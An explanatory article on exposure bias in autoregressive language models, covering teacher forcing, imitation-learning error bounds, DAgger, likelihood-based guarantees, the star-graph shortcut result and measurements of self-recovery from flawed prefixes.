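# Exposure bias in autoregressive language models: is it a real problem?

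## What is exposure bias?

Exposure bias is a proposed weakness of language models that comes from a difference between training and use. During training, a model predicts each next word of a text that someone else wrote. In use, the model writes the text itself, so each prediction depends on words it produced earlier, including any bad ones. The term refers both to this difference and to the damage researchers attribute to it, mainly small mistakes that lead to further mistakes until a long text becomes incoherent. Researchers have argued since 2015 about how much damage there is.

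### Predicting text and writing it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" less. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix, and runs the model again on the longer prefix. A model that generates text this way, with each token conditioned on the ones before it, is called autoregressive. GPT, Claude and Llama are all autoregressive.

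Training adjusts the model's parameters until it gives high probability to text that people really wrote. For a training text with tokens w₁, w₂, …, w_T, the quantity to minimize is the negative log-likelihood:

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

Each term is a penalty for one token. If the training text continues with "all", and the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, the penalty is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.99, it would be about 0.01. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities (the chain rule of probability), so the sum of the penalties is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole text. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the likelihood of the data.

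The tokens to the right of the bar in the formula come from the training text. Suppose the model would have picked "the" where the text has "all". The training procedure applies the penalty, discards the guess, and moves on to the next prediction with the prefix "So long and thanks for all". This is called teacher forcing, a name that *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) traces to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. It is like an exam in which each part builds on the previous answer, but the teacher marks each answer and gives the student the correct one before the next part. A mistake loses the student one mark and doesn't affect the later parts.

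In free-running generation, the model continues from its own output instead of a reference text. If it picks "the", as it will about a third of the time when it samples, the next prefix is "So long and thanks for the", and the rest of the sentence has to fit. That does no harm here, because many good sentences begin that way. But a wrong date or a garbled word would also stay in the prefix, and the model would have to continue from it.

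Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, distinguishes teacher forcing from exposure bias, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Teacher forcing is the possible cause, and exposure bias is the symptom. Schmidt adds that teacher forcing follows from maximizing the likelihood of the data with an autoregressive model, because the chain rule factors that likelihood into predictions of each token given the data tokens before it.

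### Where the worry came from

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described the problem, without naming it, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They worked on tasks such as image captioning, using recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one token to the next. They argued that a wrong token early in a caption can push the model into "a part of the state space it has never seen at training time". The model hasn't been trained to continue from there, so the first mistake can quickly lead to more. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced some tokens in the training prefixes with ones the model had generated.

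In November of the same year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (2015) named the discrepancy exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, because the model is "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own predictions". They proposed training on whole generated sequences instead. In the abstract they write that errors "may accumulate along the way", but in the introduction they write that errors "will quickly accumulate". Much of the later argument is about which claim is right. Ranzato and colleagues had short texts in mind, typically 10 to 30 words.

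Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers in control and reinforcement learning had already met this problem, and Ranzato and colleagues credited Daumé and colleagues (2009) with the idea of letting a model use its own predictions during training. Behavior cloning, which trains a system to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions, has the same difficulty when the system's own actions lead to situations the expert never encountered. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) later made the link exact by showing that teacher forcing is behavior cloning if each token is treated as an action and each prefix as the situation in which the model acts.

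Most language models are now transformers, a different kind of network from the ones that raised concerns about exposure bias in 2015, but the training procedure is the same. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) still describe it as ignoring what the model predicted and always supplying the correct history.

### Mismatch, harm and growth

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, objected that the original claim was not well defined. To test it, they had to separate the three claims it contains.

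- **Mismatch:** the prefixes that a model meets in training differ from those it produces in generation.
- **Harm:** because of this difference, the model's output is worse than it would be if it could continue from data prefixes.
- **Growth:** the loss of quality increases with the length of the text.

Nobody disputes that the prefixes a model generates differ statistically from those in its training data. They would match only if the model had learned the true distribution of text perfectly, and no real model has. Even He and colleagues, who are sceptical of other claims about exposure bias, accept that the mismatch exists. Lamb and colleagues saw it inside a network they had trained to synthesize vocal sound. When they plotted the network's internal states in two dimensions, the states from teacher forcing and free-running generation lay in clearly separate regions by step 500.

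The mismatch alone doesn't prove that the model's output gets worse or that the harm grows with length, and both claims are contested. A model may perform well on prefixes that differ a little from its training data. It may also do slightly worse on its own prefixes at every length, in which case the mismatch causes harm that doesn't grow.

A hypothetical example shows how errors can compound. Suppose a model gets 1% of tokens wrong when its prefix contains no errors. Under teacher forcing, every prefix is error-free, so the expected number of errors in 100 tokens is 1.0. Now suppose the model runs freely and gets 10% of tokens wrong after its first error. The probability that the first t − 1 tokens are all correct is 0.99 to the power t − 1. Summed over 100 positions, this gives an average of about 63.4 tokens written with an error-free prefix and 36.6 written after the first error. The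 expected number of errors is then 0.01 × 63.4 + 0.10 × 36.6, or about 4.3.

If instead the model's error rate drops back to 1% immediately after a mistake, the count stays at 1.0, as under teacher forcing. This return to normal quality after a flawed prefix is called self-recovery. In an intermediate case, where the rate rises to 10% only for the token right after an error, 100 tokens contain about 1.1 errors.

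| Tokens generated | Full recovery at once (same as teacher forcing) | 10% error rate for one token after each error | 10% error rate for good after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 91 |

All three columns describe a model with the same mismatch and the same accuracy on clean text. In the middle column, the model makes about a tenth more errors than under teacher forcing, whether the text is short or long. The error rate rises substantially with length only in the last column, from 1% per token at the start towards 10%. At 20 tokens, about the length of a caption, even that model makes well under one error on average. At 1,000 tokens, it makes nine times as many errors as it would on clean text.

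Of the 4.3 errors in the bad case of the example, only 3.3 count as exposure bias, because they come from the model's own flawed prefixes. The other 1.0 would have occurred anyway. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make a related distinction in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, arguing that on some tasks teacher forcing fails to produce a model that is accurate even on clean prefixes. Such a model writes badly, but its problems start before its own output enters the prefix. The usual complaint about compounding errors assumes that the model is accurate on clean prefixes.

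Researchers disagree about which column of the table real models resemble. The question is harder to settle than it looks in the table, because real text has no sharp line between right and wrong tokens. A sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, so researchers have to choose a measure of quality, and they have chosen different ones. Arora and colleagues, who described an "active debate" over exposure bias, concluded that errors do accumulate, while He and colleagues concluded that exposure bias could be an overestimated problem.

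The disagreement has lasted into 2026. In May, *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reported that errors accumulated rapidly in a small model that had learned to reason from larger models' written solutions. In November, *S²LMR* (2026) described a system that selects relevant passages from a long document in sequence, and found the gap tolerable. As the documents got longer, training that system on its own noisy predictions hurt performance more than teacher forcing did. But a system that selects existing passages can go wrong in far fewer ways than one that composes text, so we can infer little from this result about the writing of long answers.

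### Training after pretraining

In 2015, a language model typically went through one kind of training. Developers now train models in several stages, which differ in whose text the prefixes come from.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an already trained model on example answers written by people or by a stronger model. It uses the same loss as the earlier training, so it is teacher forcing on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) restates the 2015 worry as a problem with SFT.

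Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score usually applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify which token made it worse.

On-policy data are training sequences sampled from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that selects the next action, and here the policy is the language model. Text from any other source, such as a textbook or a stronger model, is off-policy.

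*On-Policy Distillation*, an account of one such training method by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain the difference. Learning from off-policy data is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves, but in positions a beginner will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning is like playing one's own games without a coach and finding out only at the end who won, but the beginner does get practice in the positions beginners reach. Similarly, training on on-policy data removes the mismatch because the model is trained on prefixes it generated. This doesn't establish whether the mismatch was harmful, or whether removing it explains any improvement that follows.

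### Why the question came back

Developers now use language models as agents, which run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Their tasks have a far longer horizon, measured in steps or tokens, than Ranzato and colleagues had in mind. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) concerns supervised training on recorded sessions of up to about 16,000 tokens, several hundred times the length of a 2015 caption or translation. If error growth is real, it should matter most here, as the bottom row of the table suggests. Mistakes can also last longer. An agent that deletes the wrong file has changed the conditions for every later step, and *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes a milder case in search systems, where one wrongly chosen passage stays in the query for the rest of the search. But an agent also gets information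 that a captioning model never had. A failed test or an error message can reveal a mistake in time to fix it, if the model has learned to use such signals. Recordings of an expert who seldom goes wrong contain few examples of how to do that, so the question about prefixes now bears on how developers should train agents.

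## Does theory say that errors must multiply with length?

Researchers have proved that errors can grow rapidly with length in the worst case, but needn't grow at all under other assumptions. The argument for growth comes from imitation learning, which includes behavior cloning. For a language model, the experts being imitated are the people who wrote the training text.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the argument in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Their programs learned to play a racing game and Mario Bros. from recordings of an expert. In these games, one mistake can soon lead to screens the expert never saw. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a similar "vicious cycle of errors" in driving.

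To see how large the damage can be, take a task with T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Behavior cloning has produced a learner that disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation the expert would have reached. Until its first mistake, the learner is still in such situations, so the probability that it makes its first mistake at step t is at most ε. After that, its behavior could be anything. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which comes to T − t + 1. The total over all the steps where the first mistake could fall is:

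extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the sum above is 50.5. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be Tε, or 1. Ross and Bagnell's bound, T²ε, is about twice the sum because they fix only the average error rate over the steps, and the mistakes might be concentrated near the start. Here the bound is 100, the cost of failing at every step.

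These figures are upper limits. A learner that errs 1% of the time until its first mistake and at every step afterwards makes about 37 errors in 100 steps on average. The model in the previous section's example, whose error rate rose only to 10%, made 4.3.

Could a cleverer proof remove the square? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why it couldn't. They cite an example that Kääriäinen constructed in 2006, in which the expected number of mistakes is

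T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

One simple program that fits this formula is meant to repeat one of two symbols by copying the previous symbol, but it slips 1% of the time. Under teacher forcing, it makes one mistake per 100 symbols on average. When it runs freely, a slip changes the symbol it copies, so everything after that is wrong until another slip changes it back. The formula gives about 0.5 mistakes in 10 symbols, 1.9 in 20 and 29 in 100. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 nearly quadruples the mistakes, which is close to quadratic growth. The growth slows over long sequences because the program can't be wrong more than half the time on average.

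The quadratic bound, which Arora and colleagues later applied to language models, therefore can't be improved without further assumptions. But it describes the worst learner with a given error rate on the expert's situations, and it also holds for a model that recovers immediately from every mistake. Telling these models apart requires looking at what happens after a mistake.

### Recoverability and DAgger

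Ross and colleagues identified two conditions that together reduce the growth from quadratic to linear. One is that mistakes must be repairable. The recoverability parameter u is the most that one wrong action by the learner can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small number that doesn't depend on T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T.

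If a good writer uses a clumsy phrase early in a news story, it does almost no harm to the rest of the story, so u is small. A false step in a proof may spoil everything after it, so u can be large. If the writer is allowed to cross the step out or admit the mistake in the next line, u becomes small again.

The other condition is that the learner must have a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, not only in those the expert reaches. If its error rate there is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε. The proof compares a series of runs in which the learner acts first and the expert finishes the task. The expert takes every step in the first run, and the learner takes one more step in each run after that until it takes them all. Each added step matters only if the learner and the expert would choose differently, which happens with probability ε on average, and it then adds at most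 u. Over T steps the total is at most uTε. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 5.

Recoverability is a property of the task and the expert. It doesn't guarantee self-recovery, because a mistake that an expert could repair in two steps may still defeat a learner that has never seen the repair. Behavior cloning provides no practice at such repairs, and it doesn't measure the error rate that the uTε bound requires. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to supply both:

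1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner perform the task, and record the situations it gets into, including those that result from its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new learner on the combined data, and go back to step 2.
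6. After the last round, keep the learner that does best on a validation test.

In the early rounds the expert may take some of the actions in step 2, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with situations that a better one would never encounter. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which only the learner acts after the first round, often worked best.

They proved that, under technical conditions on the loss, about uT rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to produce a learner whose extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available learner on all the situations collected, which may be higher than its error rate on clean expert data. DAgger did better than earlier methods on the same two games and was competitive with the best methods on a handwriting recognition benchmark.

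Step 3 is the obstacle for text, because someone has to decide which token should follow the model's own flawed prefix, and a fixed collection of documents can't provide that answer. A language model trained only by teacher forcing therefore has no better guarantee from this theory than the quadratic one.

### What the training loss already controls

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate, which treats each step as either right or wrong. Teacher forcing uses the log probability the model gave the correct token, which contains more information and leads to a different kind of bound.

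Let P be the true distribution of texts and Q the distribution of texts that the model writes when it samples freely. For a training text w, the teacher-forcing loss is −log Q(w), where Q(w) is the probability that the model would write w by itself. Averaged over all texts, it is

average loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and changing the model does not affect it. The rest is the KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's distribution over whole texts is from the distribution of real texts. Minimizing the teacher-forcing loss therefore brings the distribution of freely generated texts closer to that of real ones.

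In practice the KL divergence never reaches zero, but its size limits how bad the output can be. By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, with prefixes from real text. If the average per token is ε, the total is Tε. (This ε is no longer an error rate.) A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event:

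total variation distance ≤ √(Tε/2)

Now let a judge score each text between 0 and 1 for coherence, correctness or anything else. The average score of the model's texts can't fall below the average score of real texts by more than the total variation distance. This gives a limit on the loss of quality in free-running generation, calculated entirely from an error on data prefixes:

| Tokens (T) | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
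|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.71 | no guarantee |

Quality can't fall by more than 1, so the bound is useful only when Tε is below 2. At 1,000 tokens, ε has to be below 0.002. Developers can't easily tell whether a real model achieves this, because they can measure its average loss but don't know how much of that loss is the entropy of text. The bound also applies only to plain sampling, because a program that always picks the most likely token, or otherwise alters the probabilities, generates texts from a distribution other than Q.

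The bound has another weakness because of the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence is an average over real texts, so it penalizes a model for giving them too little probability but doesn't directly measure what else the model might write. A model can therefore have a training loss that looks nearly perfect and still fail visibly. Suppose it writes perfectly 90% of the time and produces gibberish the other 10%. Every real text then has 0.9 times its proper probability, and the KL divergence is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, for the whole text. Spread over 100 tokens, that is about 0.001 per token. A judge would notice the gibberish long before a developer noticed the difference in the loss. The inequality still holds, since it allows a drop of up to 0.23 and the real drop is at most 0.10.

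This bound also grows with length, as the square root of T, if the error per token stays the same. But a model trained on a thousand long documents may have a smaller error per token than one trained on a thousand short ones, because it has more tokens to learn from.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the two effects can cancel. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), who restate the theorem for language models in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the gap between P and Q by the Hellinger distance, another distance between distributions, whose square runs from 0 to 2. Suppose training chooses among a finite set of candidate models by maximizing the likelihood of n independent training texts. If one of the candidates is exactly right, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

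squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 log(number of candidates/δ)/n

Text length doesn't appear in the formula. With a million candidates, 10,000 training texts and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0037. The average quality score falls short of the expert's by no more than the distance itself, about 0.06, whether the texts have 20 tokens or 20,000. If the expert always responds to the same prefix in the same way, as when a problem has one permitted solution, a sharper bound limits the shortfall to about 0.015.

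The result doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. They added up a penalty at every step, so the maximum total grew with T. On that scale, the shortfall of 0.06 becomes 6 at 100 steps and 60 at 1,000, which is linear growth, as if mistakes had no effect on later steps. The quadratic bound covers any learner with a given error rate, however it was trained. Foster, Block and Misra considered a learner that maximizes likelihood, and showed that the logarithmic loss gives better guarantees for long sequences than counting errors does. In experiments in two environments, one of them an Atari game, the learner's shortfall didn't increase with the horizon, and in the Atari game it fell slightly.

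The theorem assumes that training finds the candidate with the highest likelihood, and that the training texts are independent samples from the distribution the model is supposed to imitate. It also assumes that the set of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the text. This is plausible for a transformer, which uses the same parameters at every position, but wouldn't be if each position had its own. Finally, the number of candidates can't be too large for the amount of training data. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the natural logarithm of their number is about 11 billion. By this crude count, the bound is uninformative unless there are more than 22 billion training texts. Finer ways of counting candidates can improve the figure, but the theorem is still not a guarantee about any particular large model.

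### When no available model is right

The assumption that has attracted the most attention is that one of the candidates is exactly right. When none is, the model is misspecified, and training can at best find the candidate closest to the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues found that teacher forcing can produce a model whose squared distance from the truth is larger than the closest candidate's by a factor that grows in proportion to the horizon.

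One of their constructions shows why. Training has to choose between two models, both of which get most prompts right. The correct answers are 100 tokens long. With one choice of numbers, the models differ as follows:

- Model A fails on a rare kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the total. There it gives each correct token a probability of only 1/10. On all other prompts it is perfect.
- Model B is perfect on the rare prompts, but on another kind, which makes up 23% of the total, it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

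Model A fails on 0.1% of prompts and model B on 4.6%, so almost any user would prefer A, but teacher forcing selects B because its average loss is lower. On the prompts where A fails, its loss is higher by log 10 for each of the 100 tokens, or 230 in total, which adds 0.23 to its average loss. B's loss is higher by log(5/4), or 0.22 per answer, on 23% of prompts, which adds only 0.05. Users count a ruined answer as one failure regardless of its length, but the loss is summed over every token, so the longer the answers, the more a rare failure can outweigh a common one. In this construction B fails 46 times as often as A at 100 tokens, and in versions built for longer answers the ratio rises in proportion to the length.

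Rohatgi and colleagues call this error amplification and treat the term as another name for exposure bias. But neither model in the example gets worse as it writes. When B errs, it errs only in the first token, and the rest of its answer is correct. The penalty for choosing the wrong model grows with length, but this doesn't prove that a language model's own errors cause it to make more of them.

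Changing the loss function doesn't remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that fits the model one position at a time, using only the expert's behavior up to that position, can end up worse than the best candidate by a factor proportional to the horizon, even with unlimited data. The theorem covers every loss that adds up separate penalties for each token, when each position has its own parameters. It also covers some methods that train on situations the learner itself reaches, such as forward training, a forerunner of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step.

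Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of the proof. First, it works best for models that share no parameters between positions, whereas transformers do share them. Second, in the example they construct, the squared distance of the best candidate from the truth is 2 to the power −H, where H is the horizon. At 100 tokens that is less than 10⁻³⁰, and a value a hundred times larger would still be too small to observe. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't establish that ordinary next-token training does serious harm.

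The data contain enough information to avoid the amplification. The ρ-estimator compares candidates by the probabilities they give to whole sequences, and limits how much any single sequence can count. In the example above, this would stop the rare prompts from dominating. Its result is worse than the best candidate by at most a constant factor, at any length, but it requires an optimization that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can do much better than next-token prediction in the worst case, even for a simple class of models. Learning in blocks of K tokens is a compromise that reduces the factor from H to about H/K. They proved that this can work for models with only two possible tokens, though the computation required rises steeply with K.

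Large language models must be misspecified in the literal sense, since no finite network reproduces the distribution of everything people write. Rohatgi and colleagues give limited capacity as a reason to expect misspecification, along with the training of small models to imitate stronger ones. But the theory measures misspecification by the distance between the best available model and the truth over whole sequences, and for long texts that distance is probably close to its maximum. If the best model's squared Hellinger distance were 0.01 on each token, and the tokens contributed independently, the distance over 1,000 tokens would be 1.99 out of a possible 2. Multiplying this by the horizon gives no useful bound, and even the guarantee for the ρ-estimator becomes uninformative. In their conclusion, Rohatgi and colleagues doubt whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining.

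Next-token training also avoids the problem without any change if some candidate model is close to the truth by a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence, which becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to something the expert does. Model A fails this test badly, because it gives the correct answer to a rare prompt a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A large model that keeps a reasonable probability on every sensible continuation might come close to passing on short texts from a narrow field. It is unlikely to do so on long and varied texts, because small differences in probability multiply from token to token. The theory therefore gives the most reassurance about fine-tuning a capable model on a narrow task, and very little about training a model to imitate internet text in general.

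### Exposure bias as poor generalization

Schmidt drew a different conclusion from the link between teacher forcing and likelihood. A model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing, so the method is not inherently flawed. If the model then does badly on prefixes it generated itself, it has failed to generalize beyond the contexts in its training data. Schmidt defines exposure bias as a lack of generalization according to some measure other than likelihood, usually an unstated one.

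The last part of the definition matters because likelihood is a poor measure of the quality of generated text. Suppose a model writes two good sentences and a malformed one, none of which appear in the test set. Any probability it assigns to them is taken from the test sentences, so the good sentences lower its test score in the same way as the malformed one. As an example of what goes unnoticed, Schmidt cites Holtzman and colleagues' (2019) finding that language models give significant probability to absurd repetitions such as "I don't know" over and over. The model in the gibberish example above has the same defect.

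On this view, the proposed cures for exposure bias are forms of regularization, meaning changes to training that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely. Schmidt observed that all the cures reviewed in the paper also improved the likelihood of unseen text. If training on altered prefixes simply makes a better model, the improvement is no evidence that the model's own mistakes had been harming its output. Schmidt complained in 2019 that researchers had never separated the effect of regularization from that of reducing exposure bias.

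This is a useful warning about evidence, but it doesn't resolve the original worry. Bengio and colleagues were describing a model that generalizes badly to its own prefixes in their 2015 work. Two models can have the same likelihood on real text and behave very differently after a garbled sentence, because likelihood is an average over real prefixes, and few of those are garbled. Schmidt's account does change the list of possible remedies. More data and better models should reduce the problem under ordinary teacher forcing, so a researcher who wants to show that a special training method is necessary has to compare it with those.

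### A fault in training

To show that teacher forcing can leave a model inaccurate even on clean prefixes, Bachmann and Nagarajan had models find a path through a star-shaped graph. Several arms lead from a central start node, and the goal is the last node on one of them. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and must write out the nodes along the correct arm in order.

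The task is easy to solve backwards from the goal. Each node has only one neighbor closer to the center, so following these links leads to the start, and reversing the list gives the path. When the model writes the path forwards, its only difficult choice is the first node after the start, where it has to pick the right arm. After that, each node has only one possible successor.

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. It can therefore predict every node but the first by looking up the previous node in the list of connections, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later nodes. It then has to learn the whole procedure of tracing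 the path back from the goal, and its only feedback is whether its first node was right. With ten candidate operations at each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and getting four of the five steps right is no better than getting none right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a different kind of network. They trained the models on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than chance, getting about 50% correct with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, even if it led away from the goal, which showed that they had learned only the lookup.

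Two changes to the training support this explanation. Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. The other change replaced the correct earlier nodes with an uninformative placeholder, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also counts this as evidence against teacher forcing, but notes that the method didn't work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports accuracies of 50%, 49% and 100% on a star graph for three ways of training, so the difficulty lies in how the models learn rather than in the task.

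This failure resembles exposure bias in that the model scores well in training and writes wrong answers in use, but the decisive error comes in the first token of the answer. The model then accurately continues along the wrong path, and making the arms longer wouldn't make its choice between them less accurate than a guess.

The two faults also need different fixes. If a model predicts each token well and only occasionally slips, a program that checks its work and backtracks can recover the right answer, but it can't recover a plan the model never learned. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens in fiction, where a writer must choose a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. A model that is given the backstory and conflict when it predicts the resolution may learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to plan. They concede that this conjecture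 would be hard to test.

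## What did direct measurements find?

Theory doesn't settle how much worse a model's output gets when it continues its own text, and the two main studies that measured this reached opposite conclusions. He et al. found that output was 1% to 3% worse when a model continued its own text rather than text from the data, and that this gap hardly grew with length. Arora et al. found 25% to 70% more error, and the gap grew steadily with length. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so their figures are outdated, but researchers still use their methods.

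### Swapping the prefix

If a model's own prefixes harm its writing, it should write better after a prefix from real text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the final version of their 2019 paper. They gave a model the first 20 tokens of a passage as a prompt, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens that was either the real continuation or one the model had written. The model then wrote 20 more tokens, and they compared the results.

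Their EB-M ratio compares whole sets of continuations:

EB-M = score after data prefixes / score after model prefixes

A ratio of 1 means the source of the prefix made no difference, and a ratio of 1.05 means data prefixes raised the score by 5%. One of the scores was BLEU, which measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Backward BLEU measures diversity by checking how many of the references' sequences occur in the model's texts.

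The references were 10,000 samples of real text on all sorts of subjects, so EB-M can't detect a fluent continuation that has nothing to do with its prefix. He and colleagues therefore defined a second ratio, EB-C, which looks at one token at a time. The error after a given prefix is the distance between the model's probabilities for the next token and the true ones, and

EB-C = average error after model prefixes / average error after data prefixes

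Nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, so the researchers treated a model's probabilities as the true ones. They trained a 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles, and had it generate a new training set of roughly the same size. They then trained a 4-layer transformer on this artificial text. The smaller model was far from a perfect copy, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) of 84 on real test articles, compared with 24 for the larger model. The EB-M ratio can be computed without true probabilities, so for it they trained a 16-layer transformer on half of the real articles and took the references from the other half.

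| Ratio | 20-token prefix | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| EB-M, BLEU, scrambled data prefix | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon, scrambled data prefix | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

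The Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures the distance between two distributions and, like total variation, has a maximum. Across all the measures and lengths, the ratios for the model's own prefixes ranged from 0.998 to 1.027. Only the ratio for backward BLEU rose by clearly more than its random variation of about 0.003. At the same rate, it would reach about 1.05 after 500 tokens, a modest loss of diversity. A recurrent network gave similar results.

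The last two rows show whether the ratios can detect harm. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the data prefix, the BLEU score fell by up to a tenth. That is a small drop for a prefix that makes no sense, so EB-M is not a sensitive test. EB-C is much more sensitive. Shuffling nearly doubled the error, and the model's own prefixes added only 1% to 3% as much error as shuffling did.

People noticed little difference either. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated 250 continuations for each type and length of prefix from 0 to 5, with five workers rating each continuation. They rated quality before they saw the prefix, so that its faults wouldn't affect their rating. Continuations of data prefixes scored higher than continuations of model-generated prefixes by 0.02 points at 20 tokens, 0.04 at 40 and 0.02 at 60. The workers then rated how well each continuation fitted its context, and here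 the difference was 0.11 to 0.13 points, about 3%. Part of that difference probably reflects the prefixes themselves, because a muddled passage is harder to continue consistently.

### What self-recovery means

He et al. suggested that their model recovered from a corrupted prefix as it generated text. To test this, they gave it prefixes that were scrambled or had 30% of their tokens replaced at random. The more text the model generated before they began measuring, the closer both ratios came to 1.

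In the most extreme case, the model had only 120 random words to continue from. It wrote a mostly grammatical passage about a film and girls infected with a syndrome, though the passage made little sense. Similarly, in a small translation experiment, a German-to-English model still translated most of the sentence correctly after three random words.

This kind of recovery is less relevant to factual errors. BLEU doesn't penalize a fluent passage that builds on a wrong date, since it only compares short word sequences with unrelated articles. EB-C doesn't penalize it either if the larger model would also have continued from the wrong date. The experiments therefore show that a model can return to normal prose after nonsense, but not whether it can correct a false statement it has made.

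### A model built to have exposure bias

He et al. also constructed a toy example of a model with a high EB-C. Each text has two tokens, each A or B, and all four combinations are equally likely. The model starts with A 90% of the time. After A, it writes another A with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, so its total variation error is 0.4. After B, its probabilities are correct, so the error is 0.

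- Data prefixes are A half the time, so the average error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- Model prefixes are A 90% of the time, so the average error is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

The EB-C ratio is 0.36/0.2, or 1.8. The model does badly because it more often generates the prefix it handles worst. He and colleagues argue that maximizing likelihood is unlikely to produce such a model. If it predicts better after B, it has probably seen more training texts that begin with B, so it should also have learned to begin with B more often.

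The argument is plausible for prefixes that occur often in the training data. It is weaker for a garbled prefix that never occurs there, because the model wasn't trained on it but may still generate it occasionally. The argument also assumes that the model samples from its own probabilities. Suppose the model begins with A with probability 0.51. When it samples, its average error is 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.204, and the ratio is 1.02. If the same model always picks the more likely token, every text begins with A, so the average error is 0.4 and the ratio is 2.

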